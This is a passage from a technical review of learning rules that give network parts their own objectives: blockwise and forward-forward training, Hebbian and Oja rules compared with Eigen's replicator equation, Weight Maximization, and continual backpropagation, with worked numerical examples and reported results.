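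An upper limit on the gap doesn't show that the gap stops shrinking. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the plateau is an artefact of the proof. In small test networks with 2 to 16 layers, the losses fell quickly for about 1,000 steps and then slowed at a level that depended on depth. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the plateau is real.

However, changes in a layer's inputs seem unlikely to cause a permanent plateau on their own under the theory's assumptions. The first layer's input is the training data, which doesn't change, so this layer converges as if it were alone. Its output then stops changing, which lets the second layer converge, and so on upwards. With exact gradients and steps that don't shrink too quickly, deeper layers would converge later, but they would still converge. Training on random batches could still cause a permanent plateau, because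 it would keep every layer changing slightly.

The second part of the theory concerns how similarly deep layers represent different inputs. Each pair of inputs gets a score from 1, if a layer's activations for them point in the same direction, down to −1, if they point in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues prove that all the scores can approach 1 exponentially with depth. Inputs would then be nearly indistinguishable in later layers, and the learning signals would all point in nearly the same direction. The total variety of learning signals in a forward-forward network would therefore stay below a fixed limit however many layers it had.

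This proof assumes that each layer's weights are drawn independently at random from the same distribution, that the scores are already close to 1, and that differences between inputs shrink on average from layer to layer. Trained layers are not independent, because each one learns from the output of the one before. The proof therefore describes a way deep networks can collapse, but it doesn't show that forward-forward training causes the collapse. The matching proof that backpropagation preserves variety assumes that errors travel back through the network in nearly the same way for every input. Wu and colleagues checked this assumption only at random starting weights, where it held better in deeper networks.

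In a more direct test, they divided a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks and trained each block on CIFAR-10 with a forward-forward loss, letting gradients flow freely inside each block.

| Blocks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Twelve blocks of one layer | 53.0% |
| Four blocks of three layers | 67.6% |
| Two blocks of six layers | 76.2% |
| One block of twelve layers | 78.7% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% |

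Removing the boundaries between blocks closed about 26 of the 33 points between the first row and the last. The remaining 7 points must have another cause, most likely the forward-forward loss itself. In another test, making the updates spread evenly across directions raised forward-forward accuracy in a small network from 47.4% to 57.7%, still 21 points below backpropagation. Low variety in the updates therefore accounts for only part of the problem.

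They also trained language models of 7 million to 124 million parameters and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Models trained with local next-token losses had 1.20 times the perplexity of those trained with backpropagation at the smallest size and 1.51 times at the largest. With the forward-forward loss, the ratio rose from 3.7 to 9.2.

Wu and colleagues' gap grew with model size, whereas Moon and colleagues' gap with four blocks shrank in the larger model. On the same scale, Moon and colleagues' worst result with heads that predicted tokens was a ratio of only 1.14. Both sets of results fit the idea that the gap depends mainly on how many times the gradient is cut. Moon and colleagues kept the number of blocks fixed as the model grew. Wu and colleagues' models grew from 2 layers to 12, so the number of boundaries grew as well if each layer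 had its own loss.

### Selfish or short-sighted

Each block in these networks has its own loss, which can improve while the whole network does worse. The block that passed on only x₁ had a perfect local loss but left a final error of 1. The contrastive blocks became very good at their task while the language model failed to learn. These networks also generally fail the symmetry test, as the two-weight network with a stop-gradient does.

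But none of this helps a block last or spread. The block that discards x₂ would have stayed in the network just as long if it had passed on x₁ + x₂. A free rider in a group of animals saves effort and may therefore leave more offspring, but a block that adds no goodness saves no effort and leaves no offspring. These blocks are not selfish, but they are short-sighted in that their updates don't depend on what happens above them.

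The blocks would become selfish if engineers copied those with the lowest local losses into other networks. The version of the first block that passes on x₁ would spread because its local loss is 0, compared with 0.5 for the version that passes on x₁ + x₂, and it would raise the final error of the networks it was copied into. If the engineers chose blocks by final error instead, the version that passes on x₁ + x₂ would spread.

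To make a network smaller, Belilovsky and colleagues trained one layer at a time, removed half of its 128 filters (the units of a convolutional layer), and adjusted the auxiliary head before adding the next layer. They chose which filters to keep before the later layers existed, so a filter that only a later layer would have needed could not be kept for that reason. The finished network reached 87.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.5% for an end-to-end network of the same size, so the procedure seems to have removed little that mattered. The surviving filters were not copied, so their advantage ended with that network.

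## Hebbian rules and competition between connections

In blockwise training, a low local loss never made a block larger or helped it last. Hebbian rules use no loss, but they come closer to such an effect for single connections. A connection that already strongly influences its unit's output tends to grow stronger, often while the unit's other connections weaken.

### Hebb's rule and Oja's rule

Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, a physical change strengthens the connection between them. Braun (2021), in *Lecture 06 Hebbian plasticity 2020*, calls this a fundamental principle of how activity and connections affect each other. In an artificial network, the usual version changes each weight by the product of the learning rate, the connection's input and the unit's output. The rule is local because all three are available at the connection.

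Suppose a unit has inputs x₁ and x₂ with mean 0, and its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Input x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Averaged over many examples, Hebb's rule changes w₁ in proportion to 2w₁ + w₂ and w₂ in proportion to w₁ + w₂. Each weight changes partly through its own effect on the output and, because the two inputs tend to rise and fall together, partly through the other weight's effect.

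This growth has no limit. Lecture slides from MIT prove this using the sum of the squared weights, which changes at a rate of 2ηy² under Hebb's rule, where η is the learning rate and y is the unit's output. This rate is never negative, so the weights keep growing as long as the unit produces any output. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights in the example would double about every 27 steps, and after 1,000 steps they would be more than 100 billion times as large.

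Oja (1982) noted that modellers usually prevent this by assuming some limit or rescaling. One way is to divide all the weights by the length of the weight vector after each update, so that their squares always add up to 1. If the learning rate is small, this is almost the same as Oja's rule, which changes each weight by ηy(x − yw), where x is that connection's input and w is its weight. The new term, −ηy²w, shrinks every weight of the unit by the same fraction.

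The table shows the average effect of one update, before multiplying by the learning rate, if the weights start at 0.6 and 0.8.

| | Connection from x₁ | Connection from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hebbian growth | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| Common reduction (2.32 × weight) | 1.39 | 1.86 |
| Net change | +0.61 | −0.46 |

Hebb's rule alone would strengthen both connections. Under Oja's rule, the x₂ connection weakens because its growth is too small to offset the reduction. The weights settle at about 0.85 and 0.53, where growth and reduction balance for both. From other starting values, they could settle at about −0.85 and −0.53. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh describe other forms of rescaling that keep the plain sum of the weights constant, so one weight can rise only if others fall.

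A unit's connections still share an objective. As long as the squared weights add up to 1, Oja's rule on average increases the variance of the unit's output, which rises from 2.32 to 2.62 in this example. The x₂ connection loses weight because the output varies more when x₁ has a larger share of the total squared weight. But this is the unit's objective, and it may have little to do with the network's task.

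For example, x₁ might be a copy of x₂ with added noise of variance 1, which would give these variances and this covariance. If the later layers need x₂, a weight of 0 on x₁ and 1 on x₂ would pass it on perfectly. With Oja's weights, the best linear estimate of x₂ from the unit's output has a mean squared error of 0.28. If the later layers needed the difference between the inputs, the error would be 0.72. The weights settle at the same values in both cases, because nothing above the unit affects its updates.

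### The likeness to Eigen's equation

The chemist Manfred Eigen published an equation in 1971 for a population of RNA molecules that copy themselves with occasional errors. Each sequence increases through copying and through errors in the copying of other sequences. A common dilution term then removes the same fraction of every sequence, so that the total stays constant. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, describe earlier work by Fernando and Szathmáry that found Oja's rule to be "practically isomorphic" to it. Without the learning rate, the averaged equations are:

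- Eigen: dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ − φxᵢ, where φ = Σₖ Σⱼ Wₖⱼxⱼ
- Oja: dwᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼwⱼ − φwᵢ, where φ = Σₖ Σⱼ wₖCₖⱼwⱼ

In Eigen's equation, xᵢ is the concentration of sequence i, and Wᵢⱼ is the rate at which sequence j produces sequence i. In Oja's equation, wᵢ is a weight and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of inputs i and j. Both equations are linear growth minus a common dilution term. If the numbers in the example were the rates for two RNA sequences, the sequences would settle at 62% and 38% of the population, the same ratio as 0.85 to 0.53.

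Hebbian competition most resembles competition between self-copying molecules when the inputs are uncorrelated, because each connection's growth then depends only on its own weight. If x₁ has variance 2 and x₂ has variance 1, the x₁ connection ends up with all the weight, just as a faster-copying molecule takes over a population.

With correlated inputs, a connection's growth depends on the other connections as well as on its own weight. Once the example has settled, 62% of the x₂ connection's growth comes from the x₁ connection's effect on the output, so the x₂ connection would begin to grow even from a weight of zero. In Eigen's equation, the cross-terms that describe such effects represent copying errors. Fernando and colleagues note that these are normally orders of magnitude smaller than the copying rates. In this example, the covariance of 1 is as large as the x₂ connection's own rate.

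Weights can also be negative, unlike concentrations. If the covariance were −1, the weights would settle at 0.85 and −0.53, or at −0.85 and 0.53. Some versions of Oja's rule remove this difference. *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints* describes one that allows no negative weights. The dilution term differs too. Eigen's equation fixes the sum of the concentrations, so one molecule's gain exactly equals the others' loss. Oja's rule fixes the sum of the squared weights, so one weight can gain more than the other loses. For example, weights that start at 1 and 0 move to 0.85 and 0.53, a gain of 0.53 for a loss of only 0.15.

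The neurobiologist Paul Adams and colleagues looked for a further parallel in what happens when copying becomes inaccurate. *Quasispecies Made Simple* explains that in Eigen's classic model, above a certain error rate, the fittest sequence disappears or survives only because mutations happen to recreate it. For example, a sequence of 100 positions that copies itself twice as fast as every other sequence disappears when the error rate exceeds about 0.7% per position, because fewer than half its copies are then perfect.

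In the brain, some of the chemical signal that strengthens one connection can leak to its neighbours. *Hebbian inspecificity in the Oja model* (2008) treats this leakage like mutation and finds no true error catastrophe in networks of finite size. In its two-input example, a leak of 10% only shifts the final ratio of the weights from 0.62 to 0.69. Rǎdulescu and Adams (2013), in *Hebbian crosstalk and input segregation*, found an exception when the inputs have identical statistics and a negative correlation. With variances of 1 and a covariance of −0.5, the weights normally settle at opposite signs. When the share of each update that reaches the right connection falls below two thirds, the outcome switches abruptly to weights of the same sign. Rǎdulescu and Adams argue that such breakdowns are generally absent because the rule depends on correlations between pairs of inputs.

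The shared form is weak evidence that connections evolve. Fernando and colleagues point out that Bayes' theorem also has the form of a standard equation for natural selection, in which each type's share is multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. If two hypotheses start out equally likely and the evidence is four times as probable under one of them, their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, but neither hypothesis has reproduced. Likewise, nothing replicates when a computer solves Eigen's equation, which only tracks the amounts of things that replicate. A weight that rises from 0.6 to 0.85 could represent a growing population or just be a number that has increased.

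### Claims that synapses or circuits evolve

In *Hebb and Darwin*, Adams (1998) argued that the brain has real populations behind these numbers. Adams proposed that synapses, the contacts between nerve cells, follow the same rules as genes. A synapse replicates when it strengthens by a discrete step and mutates when it forms a connection with a new cell. Hebb's rule makes synapses replicate when the cells on both sides fire together, so successful connections spread. Reward signals, broadcast to whole layers of neurons, guide the process, and brains "evolve and adapt like large ecosystems".

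According to Fernando and colleagues, Adams counts a synapse as having replicated once it releases two packets of transmitter instead of one. They object that two copies of an organism or molecule normally separate, whereas a stronger synapse stays in the same place. They give more weight to Adams's drawings of synapses that physically multiply and sometimes connect to a different cell. Neuroscientists now know that adult brains keep forming and removing synapses, and Fernando and colleagues think this could in principle allow truly Darwinian dynamics.

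Fernando and colleagues are stricter about Gerald Edelman's "neural Darwinism", in which experience strengthens groups of neurons that respond well to a stimulus and weakens others. Francis Crick complained that a theory of selection among synapses "would describe almost all theories of neural nets", while the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod thought Edelman's analogy with natural selection was sound. Fernando and colleagues trace the disagreement to two meanings of selection. George Price defined it broadly, as any process in which things become more or less common, or stronger or weaker, because of some property they have. His definition included choosing a radio station by turning a dial. Edelman's groups fit this definition, but they do not multiply or pass on variations, which John Maynard Smith required of anything that evolves by natural selection. *Breeding novel solutions in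 the brain* adds that Edelman's process amounts to a single round of variation and selection, whereas evolution repeats the two.

Fernando, Szathmáry and others proposed that the brain also contains units that meet the strict definition. They call this the neuronal replicator hypothesis. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* is about copying circuits, while later models copy patterns of activity. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* distinguishes models that copy a pattern one element at a time, as a cell copies DNA, from models that copy a whole pattern at once, such as a memory stored in a network.

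Their main argument for the hypothesis is that copying makes it easier to search large spaces. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins 100 amino acids long, far too many to test. Yet in simulated evolution, a population of about 10,000 RNA molecules typically reaches a target in around 100 generations. Copying also protects what the search has found, because the parent survives while its altered offspring are tested. By contrast, each update to an ordinary weight overwrites the previous value.

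This is a reason why replicators in the brain would be useful, but it does not show that they exist. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* acknowledges that no experiment had verified the hypothesis. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* describes its model as a proof of principle that evolution could happen in the brain faster than neurons and synapses form and disappear. Fernando and colleagues call identifying neuronal replicators a challenge.

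Even if Adams is right about synapses, the argument doesn't apply to artificial networks trained with Oja's rule. Such a network stores each connection as one number, with no separate contacts that could form elsewhere, and an update can't turn a connection from x₁ into a connection from x₂.

### Self-interested agents that follow Hebb's rule

The claims above come from looking for evolution in Hebb's rule. *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* (Watson, Mills and Buckley, 2011) instead starts from self-interest and arrives at Hebb's rule. In its model, agents adjust their relationships with one another to their own advantage. The agents could represent people in a social network, businesses in a market or species in an ecosystem.

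Each agent *i* is in one of two states, sᵢ = +1 or −1, and has a connection ωᵢⱼ with each other agent *j*. Its utility is

uᵢ = Σⱼ ωᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ.

A positive connection rewards two agents for being in the same state, and a negative one rewards them for being in different states. An agent usually can't satisfy all its connections, so it chooses the state that gives it the highest utility. It can also change the connections slightly. A small change to ωᵢⱼ changes the agent's utility by that amount times sᵢsⱼ, so it helps the agent only if it has the same sign as sᵢsⱼ. This is Hebb's rule, in which a connection rises if the agents' states match and falls if they differ.

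This result doesn't depend on the connection's current value. Suppose a connection is 0.4, which rewards agreement, but the agents' other connections put them in different states. The connection penalizes each agent by 0.4, and lowering it to 0.39 reduces the penalty. If they keep disagreeing, the connection can eventually become negative and reward disagreement.

Watson, Mills and Buckley then asked how these changes affect total utility, the sum of all the agents' utilities. They always calculated it with the original connections, so agents could not raise the total just by changing how it was measured. Apart from self-interested changes, the model has three conditions:

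- The agents' states change much faster than their connections.
- The system has many equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its state alone, and some have higher total utility than others.
- Repeated disturbances put all the agents into random states, after which they settle into an equilibrium again.

In one experiment, 100 agents formed 20 groups of five. Connections had a strength of 1 within groups and 0.01 between them. Agents in the same group quickly agreed, but the links between groups were so weak that the system could settle with some groups at +1 and others at −1. This gave about a million equilibria. Total utility was highest, at 595, in the two where all the agents agreed, compared with 495 when the groups were evenly split.

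The system reached the best total utility in 0.08% of attempts with the original connections, and in 95.8% after the agents had adjusted their connections over 150 disturbances. The number of disturbances before it first did so also fell, from about 1,010 on average to 76. In a second experiment, 120 agents had random connections of +1 or −1, about eight each on average, and no arrangement was likely to satisfy them all. Before the agents changed their connections, 99.56% of the equilibria they reached had a lower total utility than the most common equilibrium afterwards.

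The system improved partly because equilibria with higher total utility tended to be easier to reach. They occurred more often, so the agents' changes reinforced them more and made them even easier to reach. But the 100 agents also found the best equilibrium for the first time sooner than they would have by chance, when there were no earlier visits to reinforce. The weak links between groups make any two groups slightly more likely to agree than to disagree. Over many disturbances, the connections between groups therefore tend to strengthen, even if the groups never all agree in any single equilibrium. Watson, Buckley and Mills had already seen this effect in an ordinary neural network with Hebbian learning, which they describe in *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*.

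Without disturbances, the same self-interested changes do not help. The agents settle into the first equilibrium they reach, and strengthening the connections that support it makes it harder to leave. If the groups split evenly, they would stay that way, with a total utility of 495. Changing the connections faster would have a similar effect, because the system would become fixed before it had visited many equilibria.

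Agents with separate interests come to work together better in this model without common survival or a common loss. No agent reproduces or disappears, and there is no selection between whole systems. But the agents start with a good deal of common interest, because the original connections are symmetric and two connected agents gain equally from satisfying the connection between them. Conflict arises only through third parties. If A and B need to match, and B and C need to match, but A and C need to differ, one of the three connections must go unsatisfied. A meiotic driver's relationship with the rest of the genome is not symmetric, since the driver gains from what harms the rest. Watson, Mills and Buckley expect improvement on average in a wider range of systems, but say it will not happen in every case.

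### Whether evolutionary transitions resemble deep learning

This model belongs to a broader research programme. *Evolutionary Connectionism* proposes that natural selection acting on the relationships between organisms, genes or species can work like learning in a neural network. One of its questions is whether selection among parts can build a larger individual before selection acts on such individuals, which is conventionally thought to be impossible.

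In *Design for an Individual*, Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022) suggest that evolutionary transitions in individuality are equivalent to deep learning, which trains networks with several layers. They start from the idea that a new individual's success must be more than the sum of its parts' contributions. For example, a pair of cells might do well only if exactly one of them reproduces. Whether it is better for a cell to reproduce then depends entirely on what its partner does. A network with a single layer of ordinary units can't compute this pattern, called "exclusive or", but a network with another layer in between can.

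Dividing the work creates a problem for inheritance because the parts need different functions but equal fitness. If a group reproduces through a single cell, its descendants all start out the same, but if it reproduces through a mixture of different cells, those cells can compete and change the mixture. Watson, Levin and Buckley describe two solutions. An animal's cells have the same genes but take on different roles by responding to one another. Chromosomes carry different genes, but the cell copies them in step. The paper compares the responses between parts to the intermediate layer of a network, because these responses let a group determine which part should do what.

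The self-interested agents described above provide little support for this hypothesis, because Hebb's rule on direct connections can't learn "exclusive or". Each cell's type can be written as +1 or −1, and the group's result as +1 if the types differ and −1 if they match. If the four combinations of types are equally common, the product of any two of these three numbers is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the Hebbian changes to each connection average to zero. An intermediate unit that recognised one useful combination would correlate with the result, and Hebb's rule could then strengthen its connection, but something else would have to produce that unit.

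Watson, Levin and Buckley say that depth is necessary, so this calculation doesn't refute them. They cite a model by Tudge and colleagues in which pairs of genetically identical cells evolved to take complementary roles. Such pairs already have the shared fate that a transition is supposed to create. Watson, Levin and Buckley acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the same for larger groups with selection acting only on the parts.

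Deep learning can also produce a coordinated whole without anything like a transition. A network trained end to end on "exclusive or" starts with random weights and ends with units that do different jobs. These units survive together or not at all, but that was true before training too. A transition is defined by fitness moving from the parts to the whole, and training only organised the units' functions. The hypothesis may help explain how parts come to work together, but it needs a separate account of how they lose the ability to reproduce on their own.

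### How close a Hebbian connection comes to having fitness

The table applies the four questions to the parts discussed here.

| Part | Own measure of success? | Can it improve while the whole does worse? | Does it determine whether the part persists, grows or leaves copies? | Do copies resemble the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection under Oja's rule | Yes, its strength | Yes | Only whether it grows | No separate copies |
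| Synapse in Adams's theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except after mutation |
| Neuronal replicator | Yes | Depends on what the brain rewards | Yes | Yes, if copying is accurate |
| Agent that adjusts its connections | Yes, its utility | Yes | No | No separate copies |

The answers for synapses and neuronal replicators depend on unconfirmed theories. Oja's rule doesn't depend on them, and it gives a connection more independence than a local loss gives a block. Growth in the x₁ connection reduces the weight of the x₂ connection, even when later layers need x₂. The x₁ connection's strength also helps it grow further. But both connections remain part of the network however small their weights become.

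That would change if an engineer trained the unit with Oja's rule and then removed the smaller weight. Only the x₁ connection would remain, and it carries x₂ with added noise, so the error in estimating x₂ would rise from 0.28 to 0.5. Removing the larger weight instead would reduce the error to zero. The x₁ connection would survive pruning because it had grown at the expense of the x₂ connection under Oja's rule. It would then have independent fitness in the weaker sense that allows a part to persist without leaving copies.

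The advantage need not reflect any useful difference between the inputs. If the unit that produces x₂ doubled its output, the variance of x₂ would rise to 4 and the covariance to 2. The weights would settle at about 0.53 and 0.85 instead of 0.85 and 0.53, although x₂ would carry no new information. Oja's rule does not push that unit to raise its output, because the larger weight does not affect the unit's own learning. There would be such a push if the unit's learning depended on the strength of its outgoing connections, as it does in the networks that Chung studied.

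## Units rewarded or retained for their own influence

Chung's Weight Maximization rewards each hidden unit for the growth of its own outgoing weights. Continual backpropagation trains every unit on the common loss but replaces units that have too little influence on the next layer.

### Rewarding the growth of outgoing weights

Only the output unit still learns directly from the network's reward, which is a very noisy signal for a hidden unit. The layer above should learn large weights for a hidden unit's output if it is useful, and shrink them to zero if it is random noise. The hidden unit's reward is therefore **v** · Δ**v**, where **v** is the list of its outgoing weights and Δ**v** is their latest change. This is half the change in the sum of the squared weights, apart from a tiny term that Chung leaves out.

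Suppose a network has one hidden unit and one output unit. Each unit outputs 1 with probability σ(weight × input), where σ is the sigmoid function, and 0 otherwise. The network's input is 1, the hidden unit's weight is 0, the output unit's weight is 1 and the step size is 0.1.

1. The hidden unit outputs 1, which had a probability of 0.5. The output unit also outputs 1, which had a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73.
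2. The network receives a reward of 1. REINFORCE raises the output unit's weight by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.73), or about 0.027.
3. That weight is the hidden unit's only outgoing weight, so the hidden unit's reward is 1 × 0.027.
4. REINFORCE raises the hidden unit's weight by 0.1 × 0.027 × (1 − 0.5), or about 0.0013, and the unit becomes slightly more likely to output 1.

If the network's reward had been −1, both weights would have fallen by the same amounts. If the hidden unit had output 0, the output unit's weight would not have changed, and the hidden unit's reward would have been zero. A broadcast reward would still have changed the hidden unit's weight, even though the unit had passed nothing to the output unit.

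How useful the hidden unit's reward is depends on the output unit's learning rule. Here the hidden unit's outgoing weight grows when the output unit's choice leads to a high reward. If the output unit used Oja's rule instead, the weight would grow with the variance of the hidden unit's output, whether or not that output was useful.

### The goal alignment condition

Each hidden unit now has its own objective, and Chung asks when pursuing it also serves the network. The outgoing weights move, on average, along the gradient of the network's expected reward, E[G]. A hidden unit with incoming weights **w** therefore improves **v** · ∇ᵥE[G], and the goal alignment condition requires that

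∇_w(**v** · ∇ᵥE[G]) ∝ ∇_wE[G].

The left side is the direction in which the unit's own reward increases fastest, and the right side is the corresponding direction for the network's reward. The condition holds exactly only in special cases, such as some networks in which everything is piecewise linear. Chung proves that the two sides otherwise differ by an amount that grows with the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights.

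A simple case shows where the square comes from. Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 1 and has one outgoing weight, *v*, so it sends the next layer a signal *z* of 0 or *v*. Suppose the network's expected reward is *z* − *z*². When the unit outputs 1, the network gains *v* − *v*². But the outgoing weight changes in proportion to the slope of the reward at *z* = *v*, which is 1 − 2*v*, so the unit's own reward is proportional to *v* − 2*v*².

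| Outgoing weight | Network's gain when the unit outputs 1 | Unit's own reward, before the step size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.49 |

The true reward follows a curve, and the unit's reward approximates it with a straight line from *z* = *v* back to *z* = 0. The error grows with the square of the distance, which here is the outgoing weight. Units with large outgoing weights are the most successful by their own measure, so the most successful units are the least aligned with the network.

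In the last row, the unit's reward even has the wrong sign. The best outgoing weight is 0.5, so learning shrinks a weight of 0.7. This counts as a punishment, so the unit outputs 1 less often, although the network does better when it outputs 1. If the expected reward were *z*² − *z*, all the signs would flip. At a weight of 0.7, the unit would then gain 0.28 by outputting 1, which would lower the network's expected reward by 0.21.

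The errors also add up across layers, because the reward for a unit in an early layer depends on weights that other units are changing in response to their own imperfect rewards.

### Weight decay and competition

Chung recommends weight decay, which limits the mismatch by keeping the outgoing weights small. It also solves a problem in the example. Without decay, the outgoing weight settles at 0.5 and stops changing, so the unit's average reward is zero even though its output is worth 0.25 to the network. With a decay of 2*v*, the weight settles at 0.25, where the pulls of the reward and the decay balance. Chung excludes the decay from the weight change that serves as the unit's reward, so the unit still receives 0.125, which is closer to its output's worth of 0.19 at this weight.

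Chung argues that decay turns training into a competitive game, because it limits the total weight the layer above can place on its units. The limit is softer than in Oja's rule, and one unit can gain weight without another losing it. Competition should be strongest between units that carry similar signals, since a large weight on one leaves less for the other to add.

Chung's measurements fit this. After training on a balancing task, the average correlation between units in the first hidden layer was 0.69 under Weight Maximization and 0.89 under straight-through backpropagation, which trains the same kind of random unit by treating its output as if it were the average output. In the second layer, the figures were 0.64 and 0.83.

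### Results on four tasks

Chung tested networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units on four tasks. In the multiplexer task, four binary inputs select one of 16 others, and the network must report that input's value for a reward of 1 or −1. The other three are standard simulations of balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. Higher scores are better, and they are averaged over all episodes of ten runs, so they reflect the speed of learning as well as the final result.

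| Training of the hidden units | Multiplexer | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a broadcast reward | 0.29 | 163.9 | −134.2 | −94.2 |
| Weight Maximization | 0.81 | 390.4 | −97.1 | 111.2 |
| Straight-through backpropagation | 0.76 | 420.7 | −98.6 | 47.5 |
| Backpropagation | 0.84 | 411.8 | −91.8 | 71.8 |

Weight Maximization did far better than a broadcast reward on every task and slightly worse than backpropagation on three of the four. The comparison with backpropagation is imperfect because the backpropagation networks used ordinary units with continuous outputs. Weight Maximization benefited from larger networks on the multiplexer task, whereas REINFORCE did best with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units.

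These results depend on keeping the weights small. Chung (2023), in *Unbiased Weight Maximization*, reran the multiplexer task without weight decay. Weight Maximization learned quickly for about a million episodes and then got steadily worse as the weights grew.

The same report describes a rule that removes the mismatch by using the slope of the reward at a random point between 0 and 1 instead of at the unit's actual output. In the example, the slope at a point *u* is *v* − 2*v*²*u*, which averages to *v* − *v*², exactly the network's gain. This gives every unit the network's objective again, with a less noisy estimate of its own contribution. The rule worked well at every network size Chung tried, but it needs information from the whole layer, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of units. The unit also no longer maximizes its outgoing weights.

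### Replacing units with low utility

Researchers had already used the size of a unit's outgoing weights to decide which units to keep. They replaced hidden units whose outgoing weights were small with new units whose incoming weights were random. These methods worked only in very simple networks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, developed a version for deep networks to keep them from getting worse at learning new tasks over long periods of training. In one experiment, each task was to tell two kinds of ImageNet photographs apart, such as cats and houses. Networks trained with backpropagation reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a single-layer network, and sometimes worse. Many units had become inactive or nearly identical to others.

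Their method, continual backpropagation, trains all the weights on the common loss and also gives each hidden unit a utility, which it updates at every step:

*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|

Here *h* is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. For example, a unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −1.5 contributes 2 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 4 at that step. If its utility was 3, it rises to 3.01.

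Every so often, the algorithm resets the unit with the lowest utility in each layer. It draws new incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network. A new unit has no utility yet, so the algorithm protects it from resets for a set number of updates. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, a reset happens about every 200 updates.

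With this change, the networks kept their accuracy through 5,000 photograph tasks. On the last task, they reached their best accuracy after ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a network that started from scratch. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues introduced the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. By the end, the ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch on all the classes, and continual backpropagation removed this deficit. Weight decay alone prevented much of the decline in several experiments. In a simulated walking robot, the researchers combined weight decay with continual backpropagation, because continual backpropagation on its own was very sensitive to its settings.

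The method also removes inactive units, which came close to having independent fitness in ordinary training. They are among the first removed because their utility is zero.

### High utility without a useful contribution

Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their utility is a heuristic and does not measure a unit's effect on the network's overall output. It's easy to construct units that score well without helping:

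- **A constant unit.** A unit that outputs 5 for every input, with outgoing weights that add up to 2, has a utility of 10. The next layer could get the same effect by adjusting its own constant terms. A unit with the same outgoing weights that outputs 0 for half the inputs and 2 for the rest carries information but has a utility of only 2.
- **A pair that cancels out.** If two units always produce the same output and connect to the next layer with weights of 3 and −3, both score highly, but together they contribute nothing. Removing only one of them would still disrupt the network.
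- **A unit whose output goes nowhere.** A unit can have a strong effect on a unit in the next layer that itself has no effect on the output.

An earlier version of the method, in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), subtracted a unit's average output before calculating its utility, to handle units with constant output. The 2024 formula omits this step, but *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a similar correction based on how much a unit's output varies. The original formula would also favour units stuck near a maximum or minimum output, because their outputs are large, so *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) changes it to favour units whose outputs can still change.

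Unlike a connection's weight under Oja's rule, a unit's utility does not increase just because the unit's output is larger. If training doubles a unit's output and halves its outgoing weights, the unit's utility stays the same.

The utility score reflects only recent data, so a unit that matters for a task the network hasn't seen for a while may have a low score and be reset.

Resets can themselves do harm. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained simulated robots for 400 million steps while the friction of the ground kept changing. By a strict definition of collapse, ordinary training and every method with full resets, including continual backpropagation, collapsed in more than 40% of runs. Their own method, which moves the weights of low-utility units only part of the way back to random values, never collapsed. It measures utility by the size of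 the gradients that reach a unit's incoming weights. This measure is also flawed, since a unit can receive large gradients just because the network is making large errors.

As with pruning, gradient descent does not tend to raise the score that decides which units stay, so units have no way to get better at being retained. When a unit is removed, its replacement is initialized at random rather than copied from a unit that scored well. Dohare and colleagues accurately describe the process as "a form of variation and selection", but it lacks heredity, Lewontin's third condition. A unit with a misleadingly high score can last a long time without its type becoming more common.

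### Adding inheritance

In *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (Jin and Li, 2026), networks learn from the common loss, but every 100 updates a fixed budget of "nutrient" also flows from the outputs down through the layers. Every unit splits its intake among the lower units that feed it. A lower unit's share depends on how heavily the upper unit uses it, which Jin and Li measure as the lower unit's average output times the absolute value of the connecting weight. If a unit has 3 to pass on and uses two lower units in the ratio 2 to 1, they receive 2 and 1. A unit whose average intake falls too low dies, and one with a high intake can divide. The new unit inherits an adjustable share of its parent's incoming weights, from none to all of them with a little noise.

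The routing closes one of the gaps above, because a unit that sends its output only to starving units starves too. It also means that just dividing brings no extra nutrient, since the parent gives up part of its outgoing weights to its offspring, and under full inheritance the two together receive about what the parent received alone.

Jin and Li tested small networks on images of digits, letters and similar data. They trained a network on five kinds of image, then moved it to a stream made up mostly of two of them, under a budget that forced the network to shrink. With the Adam optimizer, the smaller network was 1.0 points more accurate on the common images than an ordinary network, with 24% of the computation. Choosing the same number of units at random gave no such gain. With plain gradient descent, the smaller network matched the ordinary network on the common images but was 5.0 points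 less accurate on the rare ones.

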